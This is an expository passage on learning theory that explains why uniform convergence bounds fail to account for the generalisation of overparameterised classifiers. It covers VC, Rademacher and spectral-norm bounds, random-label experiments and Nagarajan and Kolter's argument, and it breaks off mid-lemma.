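# Why uniform convergence can fail to explain the generalisation of classifiers that memorise their training data

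## Generalisation, uniform convergence and classifiers that fit their training data

A classifier generalises when it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. Statistical learning theory studies the conditions under which this must happen. Its standard tool is uniform convergence, a guarantee that all classifiers in a given set simultaneously perform similarly on the training data and on new data. The guarantee therefore covers whichever classifier in the set the training algorithm returns.

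Modern neural networks are usually overparameterised, with more adjustable parameters than training examples, and they often reach zero error on their training data. Many of them still do well on new data. For sets of classifiers this rich, the standard guarantees are too weak to rule out any error rate on new data, and researchers spent several years trying to strengthen them by considering smaller sets. Then Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed classifiers that have almost no error on new data, but for which the usual two-sided guarantee rules out almost nothing, even when the set contains only what the training algorithm outputs.

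### Training error, test error and the gap

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a newcomer to an island who wants to use a papaya's colour and softness to predict whether it will taste good. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ holds the measurements and $y$ is the label. The training set $S$ consists of $n$ such pairs. The theory assumes that they are drawn independently from an unknown distribution $D$, and that future papayas will come from the same distribution.

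A hypothesis $h$ (also a classifier or predictor) is a function from measurements to labels. Its zero-one loss on an example is 1 if $h(x)$ differs from $y$ and 0 if the two agree. Averaging this loss over $S$ gives the training error $L_S(h)$, and taking its expectation over $D$ gives the test error $L(h)$:

$$L_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i],\qquad L(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

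Computing $L(h)$ requires knowing $D$, so experimenters estimate it on a separate test set. A learning algorithm takes $S$ and returns a hypothesis $h_S$, and the generalisation gap is $L(h_S)-L_S(h_S)$. A hypothesis can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, the rule that every papaya is tasty has a gap near zero but may be wrong half the time. The gap matters because the training error can be computed from $S$, so a bound on the gap gives a bound on the test error $L(h_S)$.

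The hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is the set of predictors for which such a bound must hold. For a neural network, the obvious choice is every function that some setting of the weights can express.

### Why a bound for one hypothesis is not enough

Fix a hypothesis before looking at any data. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent random numbers with mean $L(h)$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent variables, gives

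$$\Pr_S\big[\,|L_S(h)-L(h)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $n = 60{,}000$, the two errors differ by less than 0.006 with probability 95%. This guarantee does not apply to $h_S$, because $h_S$ is chosen using the sample $S$.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a simple predictor whose training error is a poor estimate of its test error. It returns the recorded label for any papaya in the training sample $S$ and "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two have exactly the same measurements, its test error is 1/2. The gap is about ninety times the bound Hoeffding's inequality would give. The inequality does not apply here because it requires a hypothesis chosen independently of the sample, and this one is built from $S$, so its losses on $S$ are zero by construction.

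We can call a sample misleading for $h$ if $L_S(h)$ and $L(h)$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality shows that misleading samples are rare for each fixed $h$. Nagarajan (2021) points out in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that the inequality does not identify these samples, and that they can differ from one hypothesis to another. Every sample may therefore be misleading for some hypothesis, and an algorithm that sees the sample before choosing a hypothesis can choose that one.

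A bound computed on held-out data would avoid the problem, because $h_S$ is fixed independently of that data. Nagarajan grants that such a bound is about as tight as any can be but objects that it explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that the classifier does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. An explanation should use only the information the learner had.

Uniform convergence works with the training set alone. The uniform convergence bound $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}(n,\delta)$ of a class is the smallest number for which

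$$\Pr_S\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}|L(h)-L_S(h)|\le\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}(n,\delta)\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

"For every $h$" is now inside the probability, so the samples that are misleading for at least one member of the class have total probability at most $\delta$. For any other sample, the bound holds for whichever member of the class the algorithm outputs. The absolute value makes the bound two-sided. A one-sided bound limits only $L(h)-L_S(h)$, which is the direction that matters for a classifier with low training error.

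### Counting hypotheses

For a finite class the bound takes two lines. The union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs by the sum of their probabilities, turns Hoeffding's inequality into

$$\Pr_S\big[\exists h\in\mathcal H:\ |L_S(h)-L(h)|>\varepsilon\big]\le 2|\mathcal H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $h$ in $\mathcal H$ simultaneously,

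$$|L(h)-L_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The size of the class enters the bound only through its logarithm, so covering many hypotheses loosens the bound only modestly. For a neural network, the bound is still far too loose. If a network has a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, the class contains at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. The term $\ln(2/\delta)$ adds less than 4 for $\delta = 0.05$. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has $n = 60{,}000$ training examples. Dividing by $2n = 120{,}000$ gives about 185, and the square root is about 13.6.

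An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 13.6 is vacuous. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion training examples or a network with only about fifty parameters.

### The VC and Rademacher bounds

Counting hypotheses is crude because many of them may label the data identically. The class of thresholds on the real line, which label a point 1 if it lies below some cut-off $a$ and 0 otherwise, is infinite, yet it can label $n$ distinct points in only $n+1$ ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is therefore based on the labellings a class can produce. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters.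 For example, the classifiers that label a real number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ have one parameter, $\omega$, but infinite VC dimension.

If $d$ is finite, the number of labellings of $n$ points grows only polynomially, at most like $(en/d)^d$, and this quantity can take the place of $|\mathcal H|$. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) quotes the classical theorem with its constants: the probability that some hypothesis with outputs $\pm1$ has a sample mean more than $\varepsilon$ away from its expectation is at most $8(en/d)^d e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32}$. In its sharpest form the VC bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

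$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}|L(h)-L_S(h)|\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for an absolute constant $C$. For neural networks this brings little relief, because $d$ grows with the number of weights. Nagarajan gives the rough form $\sqrt{p/n}$ for a network with $p$ parameters, which is vacuous as soon as $p\ge n$. For the network above it comes to about 4, before any constants.

Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent fair coin flips with values $\pm1$. For a class with outputs $\pm1$, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

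$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

the best agreement with random labels that the class can reach, on average. It is 0 for a single hypothesis and 1 for a class that can fit every labelling of the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfy

$$L(h)\le L_S(h)+\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

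and the same inequality holds with $L$ and $L_S$ exchanged.

### Learnability

A class is learnable (in full, agnostically PAC learnable, for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm reliably finds a nearly best member of it. That is, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a sample size, the same for every distribution $D$, at or above which the algorithm's test error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$.

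Uniform convergence is enough for this. If training and test error differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ throughout the class, the hypothesis $h_S$ with the smallest training error satisfies, for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$L(h_S)\le L_S(h_S)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le L_S(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le L(h)+\varepsilon.$$

For binary classification with the zero-one loss, the converse is also true. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that three conditions are equivalent: the class is learnable, uniform convergence holds for it over all distributions, and its VC dimension is finite. The converse holds because, for every $n$, a class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of $2n$ points. A sample of $n of them gives no information about the labels of the others, so for any algorithm there is a distribution on which it does badly even though some member of the class makes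 no errors.

The equivalence requires a technical measurability condition. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of VC dimension one and a rule that always fits its sample but fails to learn the class. For real-valued predictors, a scale-dependent analogue replaces the VC dimension, and *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) settled the remaining question about the scale at which it guarantees uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) found in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that some learning problems beyond supervised classification and regression are learnable without uniform convergence.

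Learnability is a worst-case property, because its definition must hold whatever the distribution. This matters for neural networks because a particular algorithm may generalise very well on a particular, benign distribution even if the class is unlearnable. Nagarajan and Kolter stress that their results concern this situation and neither imply nor contradict the theorems on learnability.

### Networks that fit random labels

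The puzzle was already known in the 1990s, but an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it a central problem of the field. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one, then trained standard networks on these datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. They used the same settings as for the true labels.

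Their smaller dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows the runs without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With the true labels, all five networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
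|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The larger Inception V3 network, trained with random labels on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, it reached 59.80% on the test images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor.

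Zhang and colleagues also tested the standard explanation that regularisation, meaning any device that steers training towards simpler solutions, prevents large networks from overfitting. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Because the network achieved most of that accuracy without them, explicit regularisation is unlikely to be the main cause of its generalisation.

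### Interpolation, memorised noise and failure to generalise

When discussing such networks, we should distinguish three properties that often occur together. A classifier interpolates if its training error is zero. It memorises noise if it fits labels that carry no information about new examples, such as labels replaced at random. It fails to generalise if its gap is large.

A learner can interpolate its training data and still generalise well. Suppose a threshold on the real line determines the labels, and the learner returns any threshold that fits the sample. It always interpolates, and its test error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ once $n\ge\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$. Classical theory fully explains this result, because the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. The ImageNet network with random labels did not interpolate, since it got almost 5% of its training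 images wrong, yet it generalised about as badly as a classifier can.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set, including the corrupted labels. Test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted and reached 90%, the level of random guessing, only as that fraction approached one. At intermediate levels of corruption, the networks had evidently learned the remaining signal while memorising the noise.

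In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call a perfect fit to the training data benign interpolation if it does not harm prediction, and they derive a constraint on it when labels are noisy. Let $q$ be the lowest test error that any classifier can achieve. An interpolating classifier has $L_S(h_S)=0$, so its gap equals its test error and is at least $q$, however much data there is. They conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous in such cases, which seems too strong, because a bound only slightly above $q$ would show that the classifier is nearly optimal. The argument does exclude a bound that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which is the kind that classical uniform convergence supplies. It also shows that a classifier for a noisy problem can have a persistent gap and still predict almost as well as possible. With noiseless labels, $q$ is zero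 and the constraint disappears, so a failure of uniform convergence there needs a different explanation.

### From the whole class to a smaller one

The random-label experiment is close to a direct measurement of Rademacher complexity. If a network can fit nearly any assignment of two labels to the training inputs, then $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H)$ is close to 1, and the Rademacher bound on the test error is about 1 or more. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion and extended it to the VC dimension. They also proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ weights to represent any function on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their networks.

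A uniform convergence bound over the whole class is uninformative even when it is tailored to the distribution with true labels rather than random ones. Let $S'$ be a second sample of size $n$ from the true distribution. A class that can fit any labelling of $2n$ points contains a hypothesis that is right on all of $S$ and wrong on all of $S'$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$ both samples obey the uniform convergence bound, so this hypothesis's error rates on the two samples, 0 and 1, each lie within $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}$ of the same test error. Hence $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}\ge 1/2$, so for two classes the bound cannot guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

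Training on the true labels would presumably never produce the problematic hypothesis, which suggested excluding such hypotheses from the class. Keeping only the hypotheses that SGD can reach on some dataset does not make the class small enough, because SGD itself found the weights that fit the random labels in the experiment. Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that these networks lack a simple class even in this "effective" sense. Their inference holds for a class fixed once for all datasets, but the class could also depend on the distribution and contain only the hypotheses that SGD tends to pick when the labels are real. Most of the work that followed took this approach.

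It relies on implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to pick certain solutions among the many that fit the data, without explicit instruction. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a toy example that can be worked by hand. A linear model with six weights trains on four examples, with a fifth held out. In the "random" dataset, each example has a private input that equals its label and is zero in every other example, and all other inputs are zero. The "real" dataset is the same except that the sixth input equals the label in every example. Gradient descent from zero on the random data ends at the weights $(1,1,1,1,0,0)$, which fit the four training examples and predict 0 for the fifth. These weights would also fit the real training data perfectly, but gradient descent on that data ends at $(0.2,0.2,0.2,0.2,0,0.8)$, which predicts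 $-0.8$ for the fifth example, whose label is $-1$. The shared input gets the largest weight because all four examples contribute to its gradient at every step.

In any linear model, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the weight vector, so a weight vector that starts at zero remains a combination of those inputs. Any two weight vectors that fit the data exactly differ by a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, and adding such a vector to a combination of the inputs can only make it longer. Gradient descent therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. In the toy example, its squared length is 0.8 on the real data and 4 on the random data.

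This gives a natural way to shrink the class, by keeping only weight vectors with length at most $B$. For linear classifiers that separate the data with a fixed margin, meaning that their outputs lie at least a set distance on the correct side of the decision threshold, the resulting bound is roughly $\sqrt{B^2/n}$ and does not involve the number of parameters. Nagarajan describes how this idea led to a research programme for deep networks. Researchers trained networks, looked for a quantity that SGD keeps small on real data, and then tried to prove a uniform convergence bound over the networks for which it is small. Most of the candidates were norms of the weights.

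Zhang and colleagues doubted from the start that norms could explain generalisation. They computed the minimum-norm interpolator for MNIST using a kernel, which measures the similarity between images, and it had a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a wavelet filter, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The comparison is not quite fair because the two norms belong to different representations of the images, but it was an early sign that a smaller norm need not mean a smaller test error.

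## Norm-based bounds and the size of the training set

A short calculation shows why the bound for linear classifiers with weight vectors $w$ of length at most $B$ doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the inputs have length at most $R$, the Rademacher complexity of this class satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i\Big]=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big\|\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

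The equality holds because the best $w$ points along the signed sum of the inputs. The random signs $\sigma_i$ make the inputs largely cancel, so in any number of dimensions the sum has an average length of at most $R\sqrt n$, rather than $Rn$.

This calculation concerns the real-valued output $w\cdot x$, but an error depends only on the output's sign. Doubling $w$ doubles its length without changing any classification, so the length alone can't determine the test error. The bound therefore also uses the margin, which is the distance of an example's output from the threshold, counted as negative if the output is on the wrong side. Let $L_S^\gamma$ be the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. The test error is at most $L_S^\gamma$ plus a term of order $BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ and a small allowance for unlucky samples. Doubling $w$ also doubles the margins, so the bound stays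 the same if $\gamma$ is doubled too.

### Spectral-norm bounds for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, and Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks. Consider a network with $K$ layers of at most $M$ units each. Layer $k$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$, and every layer but the last then sets negative values to zero (the ReLU activation). The network has one output per class, and its margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the others. Up to logarithmic factors, both bounds have the form

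$$L(h)\le L_S^\gamma(h)+\tilde O\Big(\frac{R\,K\sqrt M}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|_2\ \cdot\ \text{dist}\Big).$$

The spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product over layers therefore limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit. The factor "dist" measures how far the weights lie from a reference point $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$ fixed before training, usually the random initial weights. In the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues it is

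$$\text{dist}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. (Their original theorem measures from zero; the version with initial weights is how Nagarajan and Kolter write it.) Bartlett and colleagues instead add up the lengths of the individual units' weight vectors, and their version of "dist" also contains a factor $1/(K\sqrt M)$ that cancels the explicit dependence on depth and width.

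The proof by Neyshabur and colleagues shows where the factors come from. They add random noise to all the weights and calculate how much the network can tolerate before some output changes by $\gamma/4$. A large margin allows more noise, while large spectral norms allow less because each layer amplifies the disturbance from the layers below. A general theorem then bounds the test error by a quantity that grows with the squared length of the weights relative to the variance of the tolerated noise, so the bound is small for networks whose weights need little precision.

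A bound that divides by the margin $\gamma$ must also include the product of norms. Nagarajan points out that a bound containing only the raw margin would be invalid, because multiplying the weights by a large constant would make the bound arbitrarily small without changing any predictions.

Some evidence suggested that these quantities track the difficulty of a task. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of the AlexNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but when they divided the margins by the norms in their bound, the results for random labels were clearly smaller. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. These experiments compare tasks and stages of training, so they don't show how the bound changes with $n$.

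Norm-based bounds also don't obviously improve on counting parameters. Neyshabur and colleagues compared their bound with the VC bound in the most favourable case, where the layers are alike and the product of spectral norms, scaled by $R/\gamma$, is about 1. Their bound is then tighter only if $\|W_k\|_F$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{M/K}\,\|W_k\|_2$, which requires the weights to act mainly along a few directions. Unstructured random matrices don't satisfy this condition.

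### Five requirements

Nagarajan and Kolter collected four requirements that researchers had set for a bound that explains generalisation, and added a fifth. Such a bound should

1. be small, ideally below 1;
2. vary with width and depth as the generalisation gap does, for instance by shrinking as networks get wider;
3. apply to the network that SGD produces, without modification or explicit regularisation;
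4. increase with the proportion of randomly flipped training labels;
5. decrease with $n$ at the same rate as the gap.

No known bound met even all of the first four. Most bounds that applied to the original network were large and grew exponentially with depth. The smaller ones generally held for compressed or randomised versions of the network, or for two-layer networks under special training conditions.

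Even the VC bound, which is vacuous for these networks, meets the fifth requirement. Its numerator depends only on the architecture, so the bound falls as $n^{-1/2}$. A bound with weight norms in its numerator is not guaranteed to fall at this rate, because the norms are determined by training and may depend on $n$.

### The MNIST experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, so the weights changed after every example. They minimised the cross-entropy loss and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. Stopping at a fixed margin makes runs with different training set sizes $n$ comparable. With $\gamma=10$, it also keeps the training term $L_S^\gamma$ to at most about 0.01, so the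 value of the bound comes almost entirely from the norm term.

The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. Over the same range, the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The two bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Making the training set ten times larger therefore cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

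A rough calculation reproduces the last exponent. The product of spectral norms contributes 1 and the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator subtracts 0.5. If the product's growth is spread evenly over five layers (in fact it was uneven, and strongest in the first layer), each spectral norm grows as $n^{0.2}$. "Dist" divides each layer's distance by its spectral norm, so it grows as $n^{0.4-0.2} = n^{0.2}$, and the total is $1 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. Most of the bound's growth therefore comes from the product of spectral norms, and the bound would still grow as $\sqrt n$ if "dist" were constant.

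Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the distance term could be kept small by measuring from a better centre than the initial weights. They trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent samples. The distance between the trained networks also grew with $n$, at a similar rate, so no single centre is close to all the solutions. Even two runs on the same sample, with the examples in a different order, ended up further apart as $n$ increased. Yet every network on the straight line between the two solutions from independent samples had the same test error as the endpoints, so much of the movement that increases the bound seems to make no difference to how well the network predicts.

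They then varied the set-up:

| Change from the main experiment | How the bounds scale with $n$ |
|---|---|
| None | $n^{0.68}$ |
| Width 128 | $n^{0.94}$ |
| Width 2000 | $n^{0.79}$ |
| $\gamma$ set to the median training margin | $n^{0.48}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.066}$ at best |
| Batch size 32 | $n^{-0.23}$ |

The median margin is a generous choice of $\gamma$, because half the training examples then count as errors and the bound is at least 0.5 whatever the norms are. The distance from initialisation still grew as about $n^{0.35}$ with a squared-error loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance. The growth therefore isn't an artefact of cross-entropy, which favours ever larger weights.

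The results in the last two rows are weaker. With a batch size of 32, the test error fell as $n^{-0.44}$, and the bounds shrank with an exponent about half as large. The shallow network's test error fell as roughly $n^{-0.35}$, while its bounds hardly changed. The fifth requirement therefore failed in these settings too, but the more striking finding, that the bounds increase with more data, comes from deeper networks trained with very small batches. With $n$ fixed at 16,384, switching from large to small batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, even though the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noisier updates of small batches push the weights further from their starting point.

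### Where the growth could come from

A bound that grows with the size of the training set does not by itself show that uniform convergence fails. The formula is an upper limit on the uniform convergence bound $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}$ for networks with given norms, which is itself an upper limit on the generalisation gap of the network that SGD returned. The growth could enter at either step, since the formula may be loose, or the set of networks with those norms may contain many that SGD would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that a better understanding of implicit bias might help to some extent, but they treat the experiment as a reason to examine uniform convergence itself.

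Before doing so, they checked for a more specific fault, which they call pseudo-overfitting. A classifier pseudo-overfits if its decision boundary is simple but its real-valued output has large bumps around the training points. For example, a network might learn a straight boundary and then raise its margin by 10 in a tiny neighbourhood of every training example. Its predictions wouldn't change and it would still generalise well, but its training margins would exceed its test margins by 10 on average.

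This matters because many margin bounds, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, control the classification error through the margins. They limit the difference between the average training and test margins, divided by $\gamma$, so they can never be smaller than that ratio. With bumps of height 10, $\gamma$ must be about 10 or less for most training examples to have margins above it, and the bound is then at least about 1 for every $n$. The problem would come from using margins, and a bound that dealt directly with classification errors might avoid it.

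On MNIST, the difference between the average training margin and the average test margin shrank as $n^{-0.33}$, and for large $n$ it was far below 10. Such bumps therefore can't account for bounds that grow as $n^{0.68}$. They may explain a small part of the problem, since the margin difference shrank more slowly than the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter later prove that uniform convergence fails for a linear classifier that has pronounced bumps, but their proof doesn't depend on the bumps.

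### Kernel norms and noisy labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, had already found norms that grow with the training set in a simpler kind of model. A kernel classifier predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, and it has a norm that plays the role of the length of $w$. Their theorem concerns Gaussian kernels, whose similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and inputs in a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space. If the inputs don't fully determine the labels, then with high probability every function that classifies the whole sample correctly, with some fixed margin on a fixed share of it, has norm greater than

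$$a\,e^{\,b\,n^{1/d}}$$

for positive constants $a$ and $b$.

The proof applies uniform convergence to all functions of norm at most $\rho$. When labels are noisy, any function that fits the sample has a gap between training and test error that does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows. By uniform convergence, this is possible only if the complexity of the class is at least proportional to $n$. For Gaussian kernels that complexity is at most of order $(\log\rho)^d$, so $\rho$ must grow at least exponentially in $n^{1/d}$. Most bounds for kernel methods contain a power of the norm divided by a power of $n$, so they diverge because the norm grows faster than any power of $n$.

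In high dimensions this growth is less dramatic than the formula suggests. For $d=50$, $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.25 at $n=60{,}000$, so for realistic datasets the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues drew two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions and added 1% label noise. The norm of the fitted classifier rose more than tenfold, but its test error stayed at about 1%, the best achievable. Adding 1% noise to MNIST also raised the norm considerably. On TIMIT, a set of speech sounds that are hard to tell apart even with correct labels, 10% noise changed the norm little.

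Nagarajan and Kolter didn't change the MNIST labels, and they present their result as growth without label noise. Their synthetic datasets are cleaner evidence for this because the inputs determine the labels exactly, whereas some MNIST digits are ambiguous. Growth without noise isn't entirely surprising. Belkin and colleagues remark that for smooth kernels the norm of an exact fit must diverge even with noiseless labels, because the label jumps from one class to another and no smooth function of finite norm can do that. Their theorem doesn't give the rate of divergence in this case.

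### How much the experiment established

Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026), LawrenceC, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wrote that the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues "arguably killed classical deep learning theory". By this LawrenceC meant the attempt to explain trained networks through generalisation bounds. LawrenceC ended the post by promising a sequel on the paper, by Nagarajan and Kolter, that "arguably sealed the deal on the whole edifice". LawrenceC admits that the headline exaggerates, and was more favourable about research on infinitely wide and deep networks in a follow-up post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Work on norm-based bounds has continued, for example in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026).

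Nagarajan and Kolter make a narrower claim. They measured a handful of bounds on one dataset and expected others built from nearly the same norms to do no better. They also leave open that uniform convergence may work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their case against uniform convergence itself rests on constructed examples, beginning with a linear classifier, and they conjecture that it extends to deep networks in general.

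## The smallest hypothesis class, and a linear classifier on which it still fails

Nagarajan and Kolter use the smallest hypothesis class that can give a valid uniform convergence bound, so a bound that comes out too large cannot be blamed on an unnecessarily large class. They describe a linear classifier with almost no test error for which the bound over this class is still close to 1.

### The tightest algorithm-dependent bound

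Shrinking a hypothesis class improves its uniform convergence bound. But a blog post on the result by Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, points out that a valid class must contain the algorithm's output for nearly every training set. The smallest valid class contains only those outputs.

To make this precise, fix the algorithm's own randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so that each sample $S$ leads to a single hypothesis $h_S$. Choose a set $\mathcal S_\delta$ of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and keep only the hypotheses learned on them:

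$$\mathcal H_\delta=\{h_S : S\in\mathcal S_\delta\}.$$

Then take the worst gap over all pairs of a sample and a hypothesis that remain:

$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal S_\delta}\ \sup_{h\in\mathcal H_\delta}\ |L(h)-L_T(h)|.$$

The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, $\varepsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(n,\delta)$, is the smallest value of this quantity over all choices of $\mathcal S_\delta$. Discarding a sample helps by removing data that might be misleading for some hypothesis, and by removing the hypothesis learned on that sample, unless a remaining sample leads to the same one. The choice of $\mathcal S_\delta$ may use complete knowledge of the distribution $D$ and of the algorithm, which nobody has in practice.

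No two-sided uniform convergence bound can be smaller. If a class $\mathcal H$ contains all the algorithm's outputs and has the bound $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}(n,\delta)$, then by definition there is a set of samples with probability at least $1-\delta$ on which the two errors differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}$ for every member of $\mathcal H$. If we use this set as $\mathcal S_\delta$, the worst gap over the remaining pairs is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}$, because every hypothesis in $\mathcal H_\delta$ also belongs to $\mathcal H$.

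The new quantity is also a valid bound on the generalisation gap, because for every $S$ in $\mathcal S_\delta$ the pair of $S$ and $h_S$ is among those compared. If $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}(n,\delta)$ is the smallest number that bounds the gap of the learned hypothesis with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{unif}}.$$

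Proving that $\varepsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is close to 1 therefore shows that every two-sided uniform convergence bound for that algorithm and distribution is nearly vacuous, whichever norm or other complexity measure it uses.

### One excluded set for every hypothesis

Most of the pairs in the definition are mismatched, with a hypothesis learned on one sample and evaluated on another. If every hypothesis in the class has a tiny test error, each one does well on almost all samples, including those it wasn't learned on. The samples on which its empirical error is far from its test error usually have a total probability far below $\delta$. The bound would be tiny too if we could discard a different set of samples for each hypothesis.

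Uniform convergence requires all hypotheses in the class to share one discarded set of samples, of probability at most $\delta$. If each hypothesis had its own discarded set, the training sample could lie in the discarded set of the hypothesis learned from it, as it does for the papaya predictor that memorises its sample. A shared set protects against this, but it must contain every sample that is misleading for any of the remaining hypotheses.

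### The bad-dataset argument

Nagarajan and Kolter turn this restriction into a proof, which Locus Lab's post states as a general lemma. Suppose that an algorithm and a distribution have the following properties:

1. For nearly every training set $S$, the learned classifier $h_S$ has test error at most $\varepsilon$.
2. A fixed rule turns each $S$ into a "bad" dataset $S'$ of the same size, and for nearly every $S$ the classifier $h_S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong.
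3. When $S$ is a random sample from $D$, the dataset $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.

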